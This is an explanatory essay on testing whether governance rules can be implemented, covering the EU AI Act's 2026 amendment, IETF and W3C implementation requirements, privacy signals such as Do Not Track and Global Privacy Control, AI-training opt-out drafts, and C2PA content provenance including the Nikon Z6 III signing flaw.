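# Prototyping as a test of whether AI governance rules can be implemented

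## Rules, prototypes and what makes a rule implementable

Prototyping a rule, whether a law, a technical standard or a code of practice, means trying to comply with it before it takes effect or soon after. Engineers may write the software the rule would require, companies may test their own products against a draft and record where they have trouble, or a regulator may observe while a firm tests something new. Internet engineers have worked this way for decades and have often treated running code as part of the case for a standard. The practice is newer in law, where it has spread mostly through data protection and artificial intelligence (AI).

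Lawmakers have many chances to debate a text but few to try it out. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024 after negotiations. A few trials of the draft took place, but the procedure did not require anyone to show that a company could comply with it. Two years later, legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In its preamble, they conceded that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

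### From a law to an inspection

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) divides the path from statute to product into three levels. Legislators write binding obligations that are general because they have to cover many situations. The Commission's implementing acts and the standards bodies' documents then specify what an obligation means for a given technology. Developers turn those documents into software requirements and tests.

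Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, covers quality management. It requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system to have written procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors the product. The article is short, and CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set out the details in EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes this as the first standard to appear in support of the Act. To follow the standard, a company writes its procedures to match and builds or buys software to keep the records.

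EN 18286 also has a special legal status as a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product which follows it meets the matching requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), EN 18286 gained this status that month, while the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

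Authorities also publish guidance, which explains the law without adding to it. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, a tool that ranks job candidates counts as high-risk, while one that only schedules interviews falls under an exemption. Before a system goes on sale, the company, or in some cases an outside body, carries out a conformity assessment, which must show that the system meets the requirements. After it goes on sale, the competent authority, the national body that supervises the Act, can demand documents and order corrections.

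Each handover requires interpretation, and the people who write a rule seldom learn what the people who implement it had to assume. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that no one can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that a reasonable amount of it is useful because it lets developers, authorities and standards writers work out together what an abstract requirement means in practice. Fixing the meaning too early would end that learning. This is a fair warning against expecting a prototype to settle a text for good. The argument is less reassuring for a company with a deadline, and it holds only if these groups have somewhere to work out the meaning.

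### The AI Act and its dates

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, sets transparency duties for systems such as synthetic image generators, and leaves most other software alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other products run. Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, control data quality, document how the system works and make sure that a person can oversee it.

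A system is high-risk if its purpose is on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It is also high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or performs a safety function in one. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, and border control.

Duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes (the 2021 draft called this party the "user"). A software firm that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and a supermarket chain that ranks applicants with it is a deployer.

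The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on how organisations handle personal data, poses the same translation problem. It grants people rights over data about them, such as the right to erasure, in general terms, and engineers then have to build databases that can find and delete every copy of a person's data.

The AI Act applies in stages. These are the dates after the 2026 amendment, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

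| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules in force by then |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark synthetic content, for generators already on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
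| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Legislators originally set August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III uses. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For hiring tools, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses, a trial can still influence the standards and guidance for a year from early December 2026, before the duties take effect.

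### Kinds of trial

People use the word "prototype" for quite different exercises. They differ in who builds, what they build and who watches.

| Kind of trial | Who builds | What they build | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Engineers close to the standard | Working software, usually open source, that behaves as the standard describes | Other engineers, who write their own version and compare |
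| Compliance tool | Software firms, researchers or a regulator | Software that helps an organisation meet a rule, or show that it has | The organisation's own staff and its auditors |
| Policy prototyping | Organisations that a draft rule would bind | The documents and procedures the draft calls for, such as a risk assessment | The organiser, who records where the draft is unclear or unworkable |
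| Regulatory sandbox | A company with a new product | The product itself, under a plan that the company and the regulator agree | The regulator, for a limited time; it sums up the work in an exit report |
| Government trial | Vendors or a public laboratory | The technique on which a planned rule depends | A public body, which runs the tests and publishes the results |

The value of a result depends a good deal on who builds the prototype. People who build a reference implementation usually know the standard thoroughly, so their success is strong evidence that it can be implemented but weak evidence that a stranger could do so from the text alone. Participants in policy prototyping are often new to the draft, so their confusion helps show where the text is unclear. However, they mostly produce paperwork, and they have an interest in a less demanding rule.

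Anyone who writes a compliance tool has to decide what each clause means before coding it, so a pass result depends on the programmer's reading of the law. The law usually exists before a sandbox begins, so the regulator's findings come too late to shape the original text, though they may be in time for guidance or an amendment. A government trial can be independent of the vendors whose products it tests, but its conditions are often tidier than real life.

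### Five questions

A rule is implementable if the people it binds can understand it, carry it out, pass it along to others in the chain and afford it, and if an outsider can check the result. A trial should test all five conditions, and the 2026 amendment of the AI Act contains a case for each.

A rule should define its demand clearly enough that two people who read it separately agree on what it covers. In the EU AI Act, the term "safety component" decides whether AI in a lift or a medical device is high-risk. The 2024 definition depended partly on whether the component "fulfils a safety function", a phrase the Act left undefined. In 2026 the legislators accepted that providers could not tell from this wording whether their systems qualified. They specified that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that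 only makes a machine run more efficiently now falls outside the definition.

A clear rule can still be impossible to follow, sometimes because of another law. Providers of high-risk systems have to look for bias. To find out whether a hiring tool puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, they generally need to know which applicants belong to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of that kind of data. The 2024 Act therefore gives providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data, under strict safeguards. Without that basis, the required search for bias would in many cases have been unlawful.

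To check compliance with a rule, an outside inspector needs access, a method and the legal right to use that method. One of the new bans covers AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. Testing the safeguards means trying to get past them, and a tester who succeeds has produced illegal material. The preamble leaves room for such testing where national criminal law allows a defence, so whether an outsider can check compliance may differ between member states.

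Rules for AI tend to bind several parties in sequence, and a requirement that each can meet alone may still fail across all of them. With bias, for example, a provider may test a tool thoroughly before selling it, and a deployer may then introduce bias through the way it uses the tool. The 2024 legal basis covered only providers of high-risk systems, so deployers could not rely on it to check for bias they suspected they had introduced, until the 2026 amendment extended it to them. A conformance test, which is a fixed check of whether one product follows a standard, would be unlikely to find such a gap. Finding it takes an end-to-end test, which follows a rule's intended result through every actor to the person it should reach.

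The last question is whether the people bound by the rule can afford to comply with it. The 2024 Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". After complaints that this did not suit every kind of organisation and was especially burdensome for small firms, the legislators reduced it to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. The new duty is cheaper to meet but harder to check, since almost any training session might count as a measure. Changing a rule to improve the answer to one question often worsens the answer to another.

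Most of these corrections came from consultation and complaints after the Act became law. It is uncertain whether a trial would have caught the faults earlier. The problem with the definition of "safety component" seems easy to catch, because a dozen manufacturers sorting their own products by the 2024 wording would probably have disagreed within a day. The burden of the literacy requirement might have taken longer to become apparent.

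### An invented hiring rule

The following invented rule serves as an example for all five questions: an employer that rejects an applicant with the help of AI must tell the applicant within 24 hours which factors decided the outcome.

The rule is short, and its purpose is obvious. The nearest real provision is Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline and does not use the word "factors".

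Suppose the employer is a retail chain that buys a ranking tool from a software firm. The tool scores every application, a recruiter sees the best ones, and the rest are rejected. It gives 4 points for each year of experience, 1 point for each mark in a test and 10 points for a forklift certificate. One applicant has three years of experience, 78 marks and no certificate, which makes 90 points, below that day's cut-off of 99.

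One method of identifying the factors in her rejection compares her with the average applicant, who has five years of experience and 60 marks. One in five applicants holds the certificate. Compared with that average, she lost 8 points for her short experience and only 2 for the missing certificate, so experience was the deciding factor. Another method looks for the change that would have got her in. Two more years of experience, enough to reach the average, would have raised her score to 98, still below the cut-off of 99. The certificate alone would have raised it to 100, so by this method the certificate was the deciding factor. The recruiter might add that the cut-off was 99 only because many strong people applied that day, and that 90 points had been enough the week before. All three explanations are true and the formula is fully known, but the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

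BEUC, the European consumer organisation, would want an explanation to give more than one factor. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC's reading of Article 86, says a proper explanation includes the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights. For the retail chain, that would probably mean handing over the whole calculation.

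Real tools are rarely this simple. Many now use a language model that reads the entire CV, so there is no list of points to consult. A common way to estimate what affected the score is to delete or replace part of the text and run the model again, but the result depends on the replacement text. One can also ask the model for its reasons, but they may not match what affected the score.

A prototype can measure how often these explanations are wrong. Its builders would construct a ranking tool whose decision rule they know, feed it a thousand made-up applications, run the explanation method on each rejection and count how often it names the factor that decided the outcome. If the method were right 70% of the time, a chain with 300 rejections a day would send out 90 false explanations daily, even if it were doing its best to comply.

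The employer owes the letter, but the model runs on the software firm's servers, and the employer may see only a score. If the firm does not send the factors with the score, the employer has to ask for them while the 24-hour deadline is running, and the firm may reply that its scoring method is a trade secret. An inspector verifying the letter six months later needs the application and the model as they were at the time. If the firm has since replaced the model, a fresh run proves very little. The rule does not mention the software firm, but it can work only if the firm keeps records and passes information on.

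At 300 rejections a day and five minutes each to read the tool's output, check it and write to the applicant, the letters would take 25 hours of staff time a day, the work of more than three full-time employees. The chain could automate the letters, which would take almost no staff time but would remove the person who might have noticed the wrong ones. It could also have a recruiter click "reject" on the tool's advice and claim that a human made the decision. The Commission's hiring guidance addresses a similar argument. Under that guidance, a ranking tool stays high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The invented rule would need a similar provision.

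After a trial of this kind, a drafter might revise the rule as follows. The provider must return, with each score, the smallest changes to the application that would have altered the result. The employer must pass these on within five working days to any rejected applicant who asks. The provider must keep each version of the model for a year. This version is longer and clumsier than the original, drops the 24-hour limit, and might still fail if the method proves unreliable, but a company could start implementing it.

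### Effective and desirable are different matters

An implementable rule may still achieve nothing. Employers could follow the redrafted text exactly while applicants found the letters useless or never asked for them. A rule is effective if it brings about the result its authors wanted, which depends on what people do once it applies. A trial with made-up applications provides no evidence about that. A trial with real applicants would provide some, if it ran long enough for them to act on what they learned.

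Whether a rule is desirable is a separate question from whether it can be implemented. Nobody should want a law that made employers report every applicant's religion to the police, yet it could easily pass all five questions. The form would have one box, an inspector could count the forms, and the cost would be trivial. Conversely, many people think that a rejected applicant is owed a reason, and they can still think so after a failed trial of the 24-hour rule. The failure gives them grounds to ask for a longer deadline, a better explanation method or a duty on the software firm.

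## Working code as a condition for a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made working code part of its approval procedure. This open body of mostly volunteer engineers writes the standards that let networks and programs from different makers work together, and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. RFC 2026, its 1996 process document, set out three levels. A Proposed Standard needed a stable text that had been through public review. A Draft Standard also needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked with each other. This applied to every option and feature, and any that lacked two implementations had to be removed. The top level, Internet Standard, also required substantial experience in real use.

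Few specifications got that far. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the upper two levels, so an Internet Standard now needs two independent, interoperating implementations that are widely deployed. A June 2026 draft, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), would combine this document and several related ones into one.

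The IETF requires implementations only when a specification advances beyond Proposed Standard, the first stage. The French engineer Bortzmeyer (2016), in *RFC 7942 : Improving Awareness of Running Code*, calls it a stubborn legend that an RFC needs an implementation before publication. TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts much of the web's traffic, was published as a Proposed Standard in 2018, so the requirement did not apply. For drafts at this stage, the IETF encourages implementation instead. Sheffer and Farrel (2016), in *Improving Awareness of Running Code*, invite authors to list known implementations in their drafts so that reviewers can give those drafts more weight.

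The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises the languages and interfaces of web pages, has a similar stage, called Candidate Recommendation, in which browser makers and others implement a specification. Before the specification can advance, its working group must show "adequate implementation experience". The W3C's process does not require a specific number of implementations, but groups usually commit to two independent ones for each feature and check them against a shared set of tests.

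### What a second team finds

A file called robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, tells crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) where they may go on a site. Suppose a site's file contains these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
```

A robots.txt file can block crawlers from part of a site and then, in a later and more specific line, allow them into the press folder. Under Koster's 1996 draft, crawlers obeyed the first matching line, so they would not fetch a page in that folder. Google's crawler obeyed the most specific matching line, so it would fetch the page.

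A robots.txt file can contain an allow rule and a disallow rule that both match the same URL. If the specification doesn't make clear which one applies, a single team implementing it would probably never notice. Its programmer picks one reading, writes the software, and then writes tests that assume the same reading, so every test passes. A second team working only from the text may pick the other reading, and the difference appears as soon as both programs process the same file. The IETF settled the question in 2022 with RFC 9309, under which the longest matching rule applies.

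The method depends on the teams being independent. Two programs built on the same library share its mistakes, and engineers who settle doubts by calling each other may never correct the text. The method also works only on behaviour that both teams can observe, a limit that privacy signals ran into. The teams can check that two crawlers fetch the same pages, but a site owner cannot learn from this what the companies do with the pages afterwards.

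### P3P and the false label

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C approved in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that browsers could read. Websites could send a short version, the compact policy, with their cookies as a string of three- and four-letter codes for what data they collected and why. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 checked these codes and, by default, blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, that had no compact policy or an unsatisfactory one.

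This gave websites a strong reason to send a compact policy but no particular reason to make it accurate. The standard also told browsers to skip codes they did not recognise, which was a sensible way to allow for later additions. Internet Explorer therefore accepted cookies with nonsense policies, because those policies contained no objectionable codes. Google's policy, for example, included the sentence "This is not a P3P policy!"

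Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which circulated online as a way to avoid cookie blocking. Under Internet Explorer's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked. The researchers could detect only malformed or self-contradictory policies, not false ones that were well formed and consistent. A third is therefore best read as a lower bound on the share of sites that misdescribed themselves.

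The software did what the specification required. The fault was that websites would use false labels when they faced no consequences, and testing browsers alone could not have revealed this.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was much simpler. When a user switched it on, the browser added the line `DNT: 1` to every request. By the end of 2012 all the major browsers could send it, and any web server could read it. Technically, it would have easily passed a two-implementation test.

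The W3C set up a working group in 2011 to agree on what a website should do when it receives the line. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about the user's browsing across different sites, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as security. The advertising industry was prepared to stop choosing adverts based on that data, but wanted to keep collecting it for uses such as market research. If a user with the signal on reads an article about diabetes, an advertising network following the advocates' reading must not keep a record of the visit, while one following the industry's reading may keep the record but not use it to show her adverts for glucose monitors. Both networks would exchange identical messages with her browser, so she could not tell which reading either had adopted.

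In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would no longer reflect the user's choice, and Roy Fielding, an editor of the W3C specification, changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser. The signal was a single character, so it could not show whether the user or the browser had set it. The main US advertising coalition left the W3C working group in 2013, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because of a lack of adoption.

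Do Not Track had a late success in court in 2023, when the Berlin Regional Court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it did not respond to the signal, because the signal can count as a valid objection under the GDPR. The court could rule this way because the GDPR already specifies what counts as an objection.

### Consent banners

In Europe the law came first. Websites need consent to set advertising cookies, and the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific and informed. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018 to communicate that consent across the industry. A website's banner records which purposes and companies the user has accepted and encodes them in a text string. The string is sent to advertisers with each request to bid for space on the page, so each company can check whether it has permission.

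The consent string is well specified, and many firms have built software that writes and reads it, but the consent it records is less dependable. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined 1,426 European websites that used the framework. On 141 of them the banner registered consent before the user had made a choice, and 27 stored consent after the user had refused. In these cases, companies that later received the string would have received a valid one recording consent the user had not given.

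The banners also steered users' choices. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected banner designs from the five most common suppliers on the 10,000 most popular UK websites, for a sample of 680 sites. They tested three minimum conditions: consent had to be an explicit act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could be pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but the effect explains why a website might prefer a banner that breaks the rule on refusing.

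In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework itself. It found, among other things, that the information users received was too vague for valid consent and that the association did too little to ensure the strings were genuine. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it. The Brussels Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds in May 2025, but reached much the same conclusions and kept the fine. It limited the association's responsibility to the string, excluding what advertisers do afterwards.

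Seven years after launch, courts were still deciding who was responsible for a signal that software had been exchanging all along. An end-to-end test before 2018, starting with a person looking at a consent banner, might have caught the false consents, but a court would probably still have had to settle the question of responsibility.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched in 2020, looks almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`. The difference is that California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop a business from selling their personal data, and its regulations require businesses to treat a signal of this kind as a valid request to stop. The law defines a sale, so a company that receives the signal can look up what it means, and a company that ignores it is breaking the law.

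In a 2022 case against the cosmetics chain Sephora, investigators for California's attorney general visited its website using a browser signal that opts users out of the sale of their data. The site still sent data to advertising and analytics companies. Sephora argued that it had not sold any data, but the law counts an exchange for other benefits as a sale, and the company settled for $1.2 million. Another California law, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

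The signal's narrow meaning made it enforceable, but it covers less than the advocates of Do Not Track had wanted. A business may still collect data about a visitor for its own use. The investigators can also see in a browser only what the page sends out, not what the company later passes on from its own servers.

### Opting out of AI

The IETF is now working on a signal for the harder case of the many website owners who are happy for search engines to read their pages but do not want AI companies to train models on them. A robots.txt file can keep a crawler out, but it has no field for what the crawler may do with a page it has fetched. AI companies have worked around this by giving crawlers different names for different purposes, which site owners have to keep track of. A 2026 workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, describes a more basic difficulty, which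 is that a preference is visible when a crawler fetches the page, but the use comes later and often involves someone else.

The IETF set up the AI Preferences group in early 2025 to create a shared vocabulary. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the work grew partly out of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. An agreed vocabulary would therefore have some legal weight in Europe from the start, which Do Not Track never had in the United States.

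The group has agreed to separate access from use. In the current proposal, the Allow and Disallow lines still govern fetching, and a new `Content-Usage` line covers how the fetched content is used (日高, 2026, *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*). An owner who writes `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` lets crawlers in and asks them not to train on what they find.

The processing rules are precise as well. In the current draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, give every category one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. They even work through a botched line:

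```
train-ai=y, train-ai, search=n, search="n"
```

When a label appears twice, only the last entry counts. The last `train-ai` has no letter after it, and the last `search` has its letter in quotation marks. Software accepts only a bare `y` or `n`, so it treats both preferences as unknown. Two teams could implement these rules and compare results within a day.

The trouble is in the categories. Between December 2025 and September 2026 their definitions changed as follows.

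| Version | Training | Search | Use in AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a "foundation model", a large model with many uses | Links, with excerpts copied word for word | No category |
| August 2026 | Changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content | Links, with excerpts that help users judge relevance; translation allowed, summaries excluded | No category |
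| September 2026 | As in August, but models used only for tasks such as classifying or ranking fall outside | Much as in August; now overrides the other two categories | Using a page as input to a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly |

The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the arguments behind several of these changes. The group dropped the word "large" because nobody could propose a workable size threshold. It dropped the word-for-word condition, by 75% to 25% in a poll, because a strict reading would have ruled out translating an excerpt or reading it aloud.

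Participants also disagreed about which models an opt-out should cover. Some did not want it to hamper spam filters and similar tools. Others feared that a company would train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. Poll respondents favoured a definition covering AI models in general, but by August the text was again limited to generative ones. Under the September wording, a model's status depends on how someone uses it, so a company could train a classifier on opted-out pages, adapt it as a chatbot a year later, and only then go against the owners' wishes. Whoever wrote the compliance software would need to know in advance how the model would be used.

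Under the search category, a search engine may train models on a page whose owner has refused AI training, so long as those models and their outputs serve only the search application. The condition is clear enough to implement in code, but here too an outsider has no obvious way to check whether it is met.

Use in AI answers has divided the group the longest. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the system often fetches current web pages and feeds them to the model, a practice known as grounding or retrieval. Publishers at the April meeting said this was displacing the search traffic they depend on. Another participant replied that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the bargain underlying the open web. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has made a similar but broader objection. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack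 at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues on its behalf that useful tools for finding and preserving information depend on automated access.

Open Future (2026), a think tank that employs one of the vocabulary's editors, concluded after the 2025 meetings that the positions on this category were irreconcilable. The category was in the draft then, was removed by December and came back in September 2026. The editors have still left open whether a user who pastes a page's address into a chatbot has supplied the page "directly".

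Both documents are now overdue. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group's public record, shows that the deadline slipped from August 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 the group's chairs reported that its last call, the final round of comments before a text moves on, had failed. The September 2026 draft, still the latest at the end of November, carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. In November, Cooper judged that the group had come close to agreement on training, had provisionally agreed on most of search and was still arguing over use.

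*Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft of 30 October 2026 by Anthropic's Kelley, proposes a shortcut that needs no new syntax. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt entry but puts an agreed name for "no AI training" where a crawler's name would normally go. Existing crawlers can read such an entry, whereas they cannot interpret a `Content-Usage` line until someone rewrites their software. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced that they would support the shortcut without waiting for the IETF, where the draft has no formal standing. Cooper expects that it may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF group decides, and points out that it offers no equivalent choice for search.

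The shared entry is already starting to mean different things. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding in its Gemini models, which the IETF draft treats separately from training. A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not train on them may find that the entry blocks both. Microsoft will stop honouring two older opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that relied on them have to switch to keep their protection. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and promises details once the company has implemented the signal.

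Site owners will be able to see from their server logs which crawlers fetched a page, but not whether anyone trained on it. The current IETF draft states that it cannot ensure that companies follow a preference. One clause would require a developer that distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to the model's training data, so that the next company knows about them. The working group has not decided whether to keep the clause.

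## Provenance standards and the duty to mark AI-generated content

Unlike a robots.txt file, which stays on its owner's server where any crawler can look it up, a mark on an AI-generated picture has to travel with the picture through editing programs, phones and social networks that the company behind the generator does not control. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. Engineers had already been building such marks for several years, so the people who worked out the details of this duty could examine existing products.

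### How Content Credentials work

The most developed marking system is C2PA, an open standard for recording where a media file came from and what happened to it afterwards. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021 to write the standard. The record, which engineers call a manifest and the public knows as Content Credentials, is usually stored inside the file.

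Suppose an invented company, ImageMaker, runs an image generator. When the generator finishes a picture, it also writes a manifest. In simplified form, the manifest contains this:

```
Assertion 1:  created by a trained AI model
Assertion 2:  the hash of the image data is 7b1e...
Claim:        ImageMaker 3.0 makes assertions 1 and 2
Signature:    ImageMaker Ltd, with its certificate
```

The assertions in a manifest are statements about the file. A camera might record the lens, the time and the place, and an editing program might record a crop. Another assertion contains a hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to that picture. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and even the smallest change to the data produces a completely different one. For example, the widely used SHA-256 function gives a code beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If someone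 alters a pixel or moves the manifest to another picture, the hash no longer matches.

The signature stops a forger from passing off an altered picture by writing its new hash into the manifest. ImageMaker signs the claim with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the public key in its certificate. The claim covers all the assertions, so changing any of them makes the signature invalid.

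Anyone can create a pair of keys and call themselves ImageMaker, so a certificate authority checks who the applicant is before issuing a certificate. A validator, the program that reads manifests, has a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by a US non-profit, describes three results a validator can return. A manifest is "well-formed" if its structure is correct, "valid" if the hashes and signature also match, and "trusted" if the certificate leads back to an authority on the list.

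After each edit, a program that supports C2PA adds a new manifest to the picture. The program keeps the old manifest as an "ingredient" of the new one, lists the changes, hashes the edited picture and signs the result. A reader can then work backwards from the newest signature to the first.

According to C2PA's security guidance, this design can reveal tampering but does not stop anyone from removing the whole manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature proves only that a statement has not changed since it was signed, not that the statement is true.

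### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In the simplest form, the generator adds a secret pattern of plus and minus ones, one per pixel, to the picture's brightness. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, measured from the average, by the same pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. With a million pixels whose brightness varies by about 50 units, the total will typically be within 50,000 of zero. In a marked picture the total is about a million, 20 times as large. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the total is still about 10 times the typical total for an unmarked picture of that size, provided the detector can identify which quarter remains.

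Current systems train neural networks to choose patterns that survive compression and resizing, but they still spread the watermark across the whole picture. A watermark can hold little information, often just an identification number. The pattern must also stay secret, because someone who knows it can subtract it from a fake or add it to a genuine photograph. Companies therefore tend to keep their detectors on their own servers, and one company's software generally cannot read another's watermark.

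Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. ImageMaker computes a "soft" hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes, and stores it in a database. Anyone with access to the database can check whether a picture resembles one that ImageMaker generated.

| Method | What it can tell a reader | What it usually survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | A detailed history, with the name of each signer | Copying of the unchanged file | Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads |
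| Invisible watermark | That a particular generator made the picture, or an identification number | Compression, resizing, screenshots | Heavy editing, deliberate removal, or a reader without the right detector |
| Fingerprint | That a similar picture is in a database | The same changes, and the removal of all embedded data | Heavy editing, look-alike pictures, or a reader without the database |

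The methods work better together. A watermark can hold the identifier of a manifest stored on a server, so a reader who finds a picture without its manifest can retrieve the full record. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies describes the combination of signed data, watermark and fingerprint as "durable" credentials.

### One picture from generator to news feed

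Say a user asks ImageMaker for a photograph of a flooded railway station. The generator signs a manifest, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. The user then opens the file in an editing program, crops it and darkens the sky. If the program supports C2PA, the file now holds two linked manifests. A program without that support may discard the manifest or leave it attached to the changed pixels. If the old manifest stays attached, a validator reports a mismatch, as it would for a forgery.

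She then posts the picture on a social network. The network makes smaller copies to save bandwidth and, like most, drops the embedded data. This can protect privacy, because the data in a phone photograph can include the coordinates of the user's home. Even if the network kept the manifest, the hash in it would not match the smaller copies. A network could preserve the provenance record by reading the manifest before making the copies, recording the result and signing a new manifest for each copy.

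If the network read the manifest in time, it can show her followers a label. If it did not, it can still look for the watermark, but only with ImageMaker's detector. Without the manifest or the detector, the image of the flooded station looks like any other photograph. A follower who posts a screenshot of it elsewhere passes on only the watermark.

The same tools can also discredit a genuine picture. Someone who wants people to disbelieve a real photograph of a flood can have an AI editor repaint a few pixels in one corner. The editor correctly records that it used generative AI and adds its watermark. A network that shows only a plain "AI" label then casts doubt on the whole photograph, even though every program has followed its specification.

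### The camera that signed a pug

Some cameras can also sign photographs, which should let a news desk confirm that a picture came from a camera sensor. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and on 27 August 2025 Nikon added it to the Z6 III through a software update aimed at media organisations.

About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends a new shot with an image already stored on the memory card. The camera did not check where the stored image came from. Horshack photographed a screenshot with a second Z6 III that lacked the signing feature, moved the file to the signing camera, and got a signed composite.

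He then generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and had the camera sign it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the picture passed validation. The hash matched and the signature was genuine, but the statement that a camera had captured the scene was false, much as thousands of P3P policies had been machine-readable but untrue.

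Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This also cancelled the proof attached to genuine photographs early users had taken. Each camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

Revocation exposed a second fault, which Nikon could not repair. A validator has to look up whether an authority has withdrawn a certificate. The coalition's software could do this, but Horshack found that the available validators did not by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When he switched the check on, the picture failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source validator, to make the check automatic. Many products use the same few libraries, so one default setting can determine what a large part of the system accepts.

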